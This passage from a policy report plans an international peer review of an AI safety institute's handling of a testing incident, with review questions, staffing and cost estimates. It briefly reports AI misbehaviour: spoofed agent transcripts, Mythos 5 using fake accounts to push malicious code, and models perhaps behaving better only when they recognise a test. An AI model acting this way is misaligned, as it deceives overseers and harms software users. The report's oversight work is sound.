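| Did the institute find every action? | All 122 transcripts, logs, a sample of earlier tests | Frontier testing | Recheck a sample and flag unclear cases |
| Did it tell the affected people promptly? | Messages and their dates | Audit | All of it |
| Did a developer influence the published account? | Drafts, comments, correspondence | Audit and law | Nearly all of it |
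| Do the new controls work? | Designs, test results, the decision to resume | Security engineering and frontier testing | Try the controls with an openly released model |

Non-host reviewers could do most of the work on decisions, timing and influence themselves, because it resembles an ordinary public audit or security investigation. They would need the most help with the transcripts, because an agent's actions can be hard to interpret and the transcript itself may be unreliable. When METR investigated a separate incident at OpenAI, 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Reviewers should compare transcripts with network logs, which a national cyber agency could help them read.

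A non-host state has already written some suitable criteria. In November 2026 Australia's signals intelligence agency published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests with model safeguards reduced or disabled. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access, limiting the agent's permissions and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Reviewers could fairly judge the institute's new controls against this advice. The institute's July decisions came before the advice was published, so reviewers could instead judge those against whatever guidelines the institute had in force at the time.

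The team should not be drawn into a debate about the models. AISI (2026) and Anthropic each analyzed why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized that they were being tested. The team should instead establish whether the institute's evidence supports its view and whether Anthropic pressed the institute to change it. Only the first question requires frontier expertise. The disagreement is mildly encouraging, because it shows that the institute was willing to contradict a developer it depends on.

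### What a review would cost

Eight reviewers working full-time for four weeks would use 32 person-weeks. They could spend one week reading documents at home, two at the institute and one drafting. By comparison, the EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If each works 44 weeks a year after holidays, training and sickness, the unit has 1,584 person-weeks a year, and the review would be equal to about 2 percent of that. An extra week for each reviewer to check facts with the institute and revise the report would bring the total to 40 person-weeks, or 2.5 percent.

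Supplying all eight reviewers would take more than a fifth of the unit's 36 staff away for a month, or 32 person-weeks. Lending two would take eight person-weeks, about half a percent of the unit's yearly capacity. The burden would be greater if few of the staff had the right skills. If only 12 of the 36 could do the work, 32 person-weeks would be 6 percent of their combined working year.

The estimate is close to the scale of the 2010 review of the US nuclear regulator, in which 14 people spent two weeks (28 person-weeks). The 737 MAX review was much bigger, with 29 members and a schedule of more than five months. According to noze, METR spent only six days on site at OpenAI, without payment. But The Decoder reported that METR acknowledges a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehavior could take weeks or months. Four weeks should be enough to examine how the institute handled one incident,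 but probably not to audit its tests of earlier models as well.

Reviewing all ten Network members every year would take 320 person-weeks. That is the work of about seven full-time people, so even a permanent international body could be small. If the members divided the work equally, each would contribute nearly nine months of one person's time a year. Small institutes could get help from a joint fund like the one Adan and colleagues proposed for the Network's working groups. A three-year cycle, like that of the nuclear convention's national reports, would cut each member's share to about three months a year, though an institute's methods could change a great deal between reviews.

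The institute under review would also have to contribute staff time. If it assigned one employee to every two reviewers for all four weeks, and spent another eight person-weeks redacting documents, it would use 24 person-weeks. That is about 0.3 percent of a year's work for an institute with 200 staff, but much of the time would come from the people who run the tests.
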